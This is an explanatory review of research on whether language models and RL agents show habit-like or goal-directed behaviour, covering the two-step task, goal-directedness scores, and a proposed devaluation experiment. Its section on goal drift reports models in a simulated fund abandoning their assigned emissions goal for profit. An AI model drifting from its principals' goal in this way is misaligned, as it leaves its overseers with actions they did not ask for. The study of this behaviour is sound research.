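
Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on a task in which it chose a spaceship and then found treasure or junk. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to repeat it after one led to junk, although the second effect was weaker. A learner with a model of the task would show both changes, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 was using a deliberate, model-based approach. However, GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions in a well-known test of reflection, and they suggested that the full picture might be more complicated.

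Each spaceship in the task is named after the planet it usually reaches, so a model could produce the whole pattern simply by choosing the ship named after a planet that has just yielded treasure and avoiding the one named after a planet that has just yielded junk. Suppose it boards the ship to Y, lands on X and finds treasure. It would then choose the ship to X, which counts as a switch. If it found junk on X, it would choose the ship to Y again. Akam's reward-as-cue agent used much the same rule, but it had to learn which action usually led to which place, whereas here the ships' names provide that information. GPT-3 evidently took account of where it had landed, but it may not have predicted where a ship would take it.

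Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran the same task on 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. They measured how model-based each one was by the effect of a reward after a common transition minus its effect after a rare one:

[P(repeat | common, reward) − P(repeat | common, no reward)] − [P(repeat | rare, reward) − P(repeat | rare, no reward)]

Suppose a learner with cached values repeats its choice 80% of the time after a reward and 40% of the time without one, whether the transition was common or rare. Reward raises its repeat rate by 0.4 in both cases, so its score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. A learner with a model has the same percentages after common transitions but the reverse after rare ones, so its score is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8.

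GPT-4 scored well above the average person, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. Across five models, asking the model to step back and identify the relevant principles before choosing raised the score by about 119% on average, and asking it to reason step by step raised it by about 65%. So instructions alone can change how much a model's behaviour looks like planning. But the spaceships had the same names as in the earlier study, so a model that reasoned more might only have applied the shortcut more reliably.

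These results are now mainly of historical interest, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the two-step task on the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the task, but in Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. It argues that an agent needs at least three components to perform the task: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate the first choice using the transitions, and a memory that links that choice to the final result. Akam's simulated agents lacked the second component but still produced a planner's pattern of choices, so a model's choices alone can't show that it has all three.

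Newer studies use related tasks. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compares people and models on a text task in which the rules reverse without warning, to test whether they infer the change from limited feedback. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which of six potions to learn to brew. The 175 human participants gradually explored the potions, whereas most models found one recipe and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Because the potion never lost its value, repeating a recipe that worked was a sensible way to keep succeeding and is not clear evidence of habit.

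*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 1,763 students on a gambling task in which players draw from four card decks. In some conditions, a model repeated its choices without adapting to the results. The researchers excluded those runs because the model had not followed the instructions. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how models weigh gains and losses, but someone looking for habits would want to examine them.

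### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the estimated result if the model used its abilities fully. To estimate R*, the researchers test the model separately on each part of the task. For example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. Suppose random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) =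 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and context length didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

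This property differs from what neuroscientists call goal-directed control. An overtrained rat that presses a lever as fast as it can would score highly while the food was good, even if it would keep pressing after the food went bad. A low score doesn't show habit either. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. They also considered using the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but they acknowledge that the repetition could be either deliberate or habitual, because models sometimes get stuck producing the same output.

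One of their side experiments comes closer to devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, so there was no point in bothering, and it performed worse on the tower task. A goal-directed agent would be expected to make less effort when the outcome seems worthless. But the model received this message before it started, so it had no established action to continue or stop. It could also have performed worse because it was imitating people who have been told that their work is pointless.

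### A key with no door

A model may also do the wrong thing because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a small text map. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance.

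The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time.

Langosco's agents also collected keys they couldn't use, but their training had rewarded them for opening chests with keys. GPT-OSS-20B had not practised on these maps, but Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training data that keys usually lead to progress in games. Removing the door makes the key worthless, which is a little like devaluation. But a model that fetches the key may be following a familiar pattern or expecting the key to be useful later, and the experiment doesn't show which.

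Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activity to decode how it represented the map. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many apparent failures of goal-directedness come from an imprecise representation of the map.

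That is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. About 87% of all moves were optimal on the real map and about 83% on the decoded one, so the real map predicted the model's behaviour better. The probe also reads information that the model may not use. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all the layers at once, not when they replaced it in a single layer. By contrast, Bush's edits to the Sokoban agent's plans worked in each layer separately, which is better evidence that the agent used what the probes had found.

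### Switching to a different goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came closer to devaluation by instruction. They studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had a language model manage a simulated investment fund, with the lasting goal of minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. They instructed it to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal, until the fund reached a certain size, and then to sell the high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones.

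The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, each representing a quarter of trading, and the researchers ensured it ended with over 95% of the portfolio in stocks chosen for profit. They then observed the model for ten more steps. To measure drift through action, they compared the share of its budget that the model put into low-emission stocks with the share it put there when low emissions had been its goal from the start. Shares of 60% and 80%, for example, would give a score of 0.2. To measure drift through inaction, they calculated the extra share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end.

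All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly through inaction. Arike and colleagues say that their test is too easy for comparing stronger models.

More practice made the models slower to change, which resembles Adams's result with rats. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced all the model's first-phase actions with meaningless sentences but kept the user's messages. The more of these sentences the context contained, the more the model drifted. A single filler message of the same total length generally had much less effect. This suggests that a model tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context, even one that serves no purpose, much as a value-free habit grows with repetition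 alone. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

The experiment falls short of a devaluation test. The model practised only within the context, so the practice would have no effect on a new conversation. The model also had to use a tool to find out whether the fund had reached the required size, and it may sometimes have missed the moment to switch. It kept receiving new prices and results during the test, whereas an extinction test withholds feedback. Failing to sell a stock also differs from repeating a learned action, so the scores for inaction are weak evidence of habit.

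A further difficulty is that profit stopped being the model's task but never became worthless. In a version of the experiment where emails and news articles also pressed the model to pursue profit, the researchers asked each model at the end what its goal was. Models that drifted more were more likely to describe a goal closer to profit. A model that buys stocks because it has come to treat profit as its goal is acting for an outcome, so its failure is having the wrong goal rather than acting from habit.

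### When the result is already in the training text

All these results are harder to interpret than results from rats because a model may only be imitating its training text, whether it persists or stops. Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual names of the card decks with random letters so that the models couldn't draw on training text about the published task. This makes it harder for a model to recall a specific experiment, but the model can still recognise the kind of situation and predict what usually happens in it.

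Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose two ways to check for this. They are mainly concerned with claims that a language model is anxious, depressed or addicted. In one study they discuss, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about events such as a car accident or a military ambush, then partly fell when it also read a relaxation exercise. Most people could have predicted these changes from the texts, so the scores don't show whether anything like anxiety caused the changes.

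The first check is a forecast, used for effects produced by text in the model's context. Researchers show the text to at least two models from other developers, tell them what the experiment will measure, and ask them to predict the result separately for a person and for a language model that has read the text, under several wordings. If the forecasts match the direction and size of the effect, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. If they miss an effect that appears in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model for its cause.

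A match between forecast and result doesn't prove that the state is absent, because a model that had it would give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber tried the method on the anxiety study, and three models from other developers correctly predicted how much scores would rise and fall. When they repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercise than any forecast. They think this is worth investigating but don't treat it as evidence that the model had been anxious.

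A forecast doesn't work when the effect comes from training, because there is no text in the context to show another model. For these cases, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the same model before the training, with the training history described in its context. Suppose a model keeps choosing a devalued outcome after 10,000 rewarded trials. If the told copy does the same when given a description of those trials, the result may come from what the model had already learned about such histories. If the copy stops choosing the outcome, the training had an effect that the description didn't. Researchers first have to check on another task that the copy can use such a description. Even then, as Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge, reading about training may affect a model differently from going through it.

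An audit of 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them found that most compared the machine with an identical copy that hadn't had the same experience. But none of the studies of machines trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out the influence of that text. The data from 13 studies supported some explanation other than a process shared with people. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but the results were inconclusive. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on the main category for 41 of the 43, but no person checked their classifications.

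The audit wasn't about habit research, so it doesn't show how well habit experiments control for this problem. But the two-step and goal drift studies described above came out before Schulz and Scheuber proposed their checks.

### The proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber also describe a devaluation experiment for AI agents, which no one has run, to test two explanations of compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more often than healthy people did for outcomes they had been told were worthless. They also knew less about which response had earned which outcome. The two explanations are that their goal-directed control is weak, or that their habits are unusually strong and override their goals.

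The experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers reward an agent for giving particular responses to particular cues. They train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. They make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or by telling the agent.
3. They present the cues again and record the responses without giving feedback.
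4. They test whether the agent knows which outcome each response earned.
5. They silence the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response, and see whether the agent now takes the outcome's value into account.

If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
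| Brief and long training | The agent ignores the loss of value about equally after both | The agent ignores the loss of value only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent still ignores the loss of value | The agent responds to the loss of value again |

The third step works like withholding food from the rats. The fourth identifies an agent that never learned which response produced which outcome. The fifth resembles the lesions that kept overtrained rats sensitive to the food's value.

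Each way of devaluing the outcome has a drawback. If researchers devalue it in a separate phase, they have to present the outcome without the response, as Adams and Dickinson did, because otherwise the agent could learn directly from unrewarded responses. If they instead tell a language model that the outcome has lost its value, the model may already have learned how to react to such statements.

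Schulz and Scheuber would run the told copy as a control for the first two rows of the table, and have other models forecast those results. They warn that these models may forecast the excess-habit pattern because so much has been written about it. In that case, even a perfect match in both rows wouldn't show that the agent had formed a habit. Silencing is more informative because it changes the network but not the input. A model only predicting the usual result from its input should respond as before.

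The fifth step is therefore the most important. It is also the hardest, because it assumes that the agent has separate components for habit and goal-directed control and that researchers can tell them apart. Schulz and Scheuber say that current networks rarely meet these conditions, because the same parts contribute to many computations. GPT-OSS-20B may be an example, since Arghal and colleagues could change its moves only by replacing activity across all its layers. Silencing a pathway could also damage the network more broadly, so researchers would have to check that unrelated abilities were still intact.

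One solution would be to build an agent with two separate pathways, but that would partly assume the answer, because Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether experience alone can produce the pattern in a machine that nobody designed to show it. A small agent like the one that plays Sokoban might be a better compromise. Researchers have already found and edited its plans, and it learned without human text, so it couldn't have read about the expected result. If researchers can't find separable components in an agent, Schulz and Scheuber would rely on the behavioural tests alone and count only results that the forecasts had not predicted.

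### The closest tests so far

There seems to be no published outcome-devaluation test of this kind on a language model or on a neural network trained by RL. Researchers have simulated devaluation in learners they designed for the purpose. Garrett and colleagues, for example, used one to show that a planner can be insensitive to devaluation.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) tests overtraining on an RL agent. The agent first chose between pressing a lever, which half the time earned a reward of 1, and leisure, which always earned 0.1. This phase lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials. Pressing then earned nothing for 750 trials, and the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed at the end. They varied what leisure earned in this second phase to imitate two animal experiments, one of them contingency degradation.

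The agent received rewards throughout the second phase, so the test measures how well it relearns. A learner with cached values would relearn quite easily. If it started with a value of 0.5 for pressing and had a learning rate of 0.1, it would prefer leisure, valued at 0.1, after 16 unrewarded presses. An agent still pressing after 750 trials would be more persistent than such a learner, but not necessarily indifferent to the outcome.

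*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports the closest test on language models, using agents trained by RL in simulated environments. The researchers gave an agent a new task in a situation where it had previously taken a certain action for a different task. The agent often repeated the old action, and in most settings it did so more often as training went on. This also happened when the training covered several environments.

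In one example, a model with eight billion parameters was holding a phone in a simulated house, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It had been trained to restate its task before acting and did so correctly, but then it put the phone in a drawer, as the old task had required. The researchers confirmed that it could have gone to the safe, opened it and put the phone inside.

This looks more like habit than anything in the goal drift study, because the tendency is in the weights and grows with training. It also fits the excess-habit column of Schulz and Scheuber's table in two ways, if restating the task counts as knowing what is wanted. But a model can copy a sentence from its prompt without using it to choose an action. Long training on a narrow set of tasks may also have made the model worse at following instructions in general, which would produce the same errors without a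 specific habit.

Switching the agent to a new task also does more than remove the value of the old outcome, because the agent has to work out how to achieve something else. A test closer to the rat experiment would keep the same task and make one of two familiar outcomes worthless, so that the agent only had to choose the other. Researchers could run this test on versions of the model saved at different points in training, and compare them with an untrained copy that had been told the same history.
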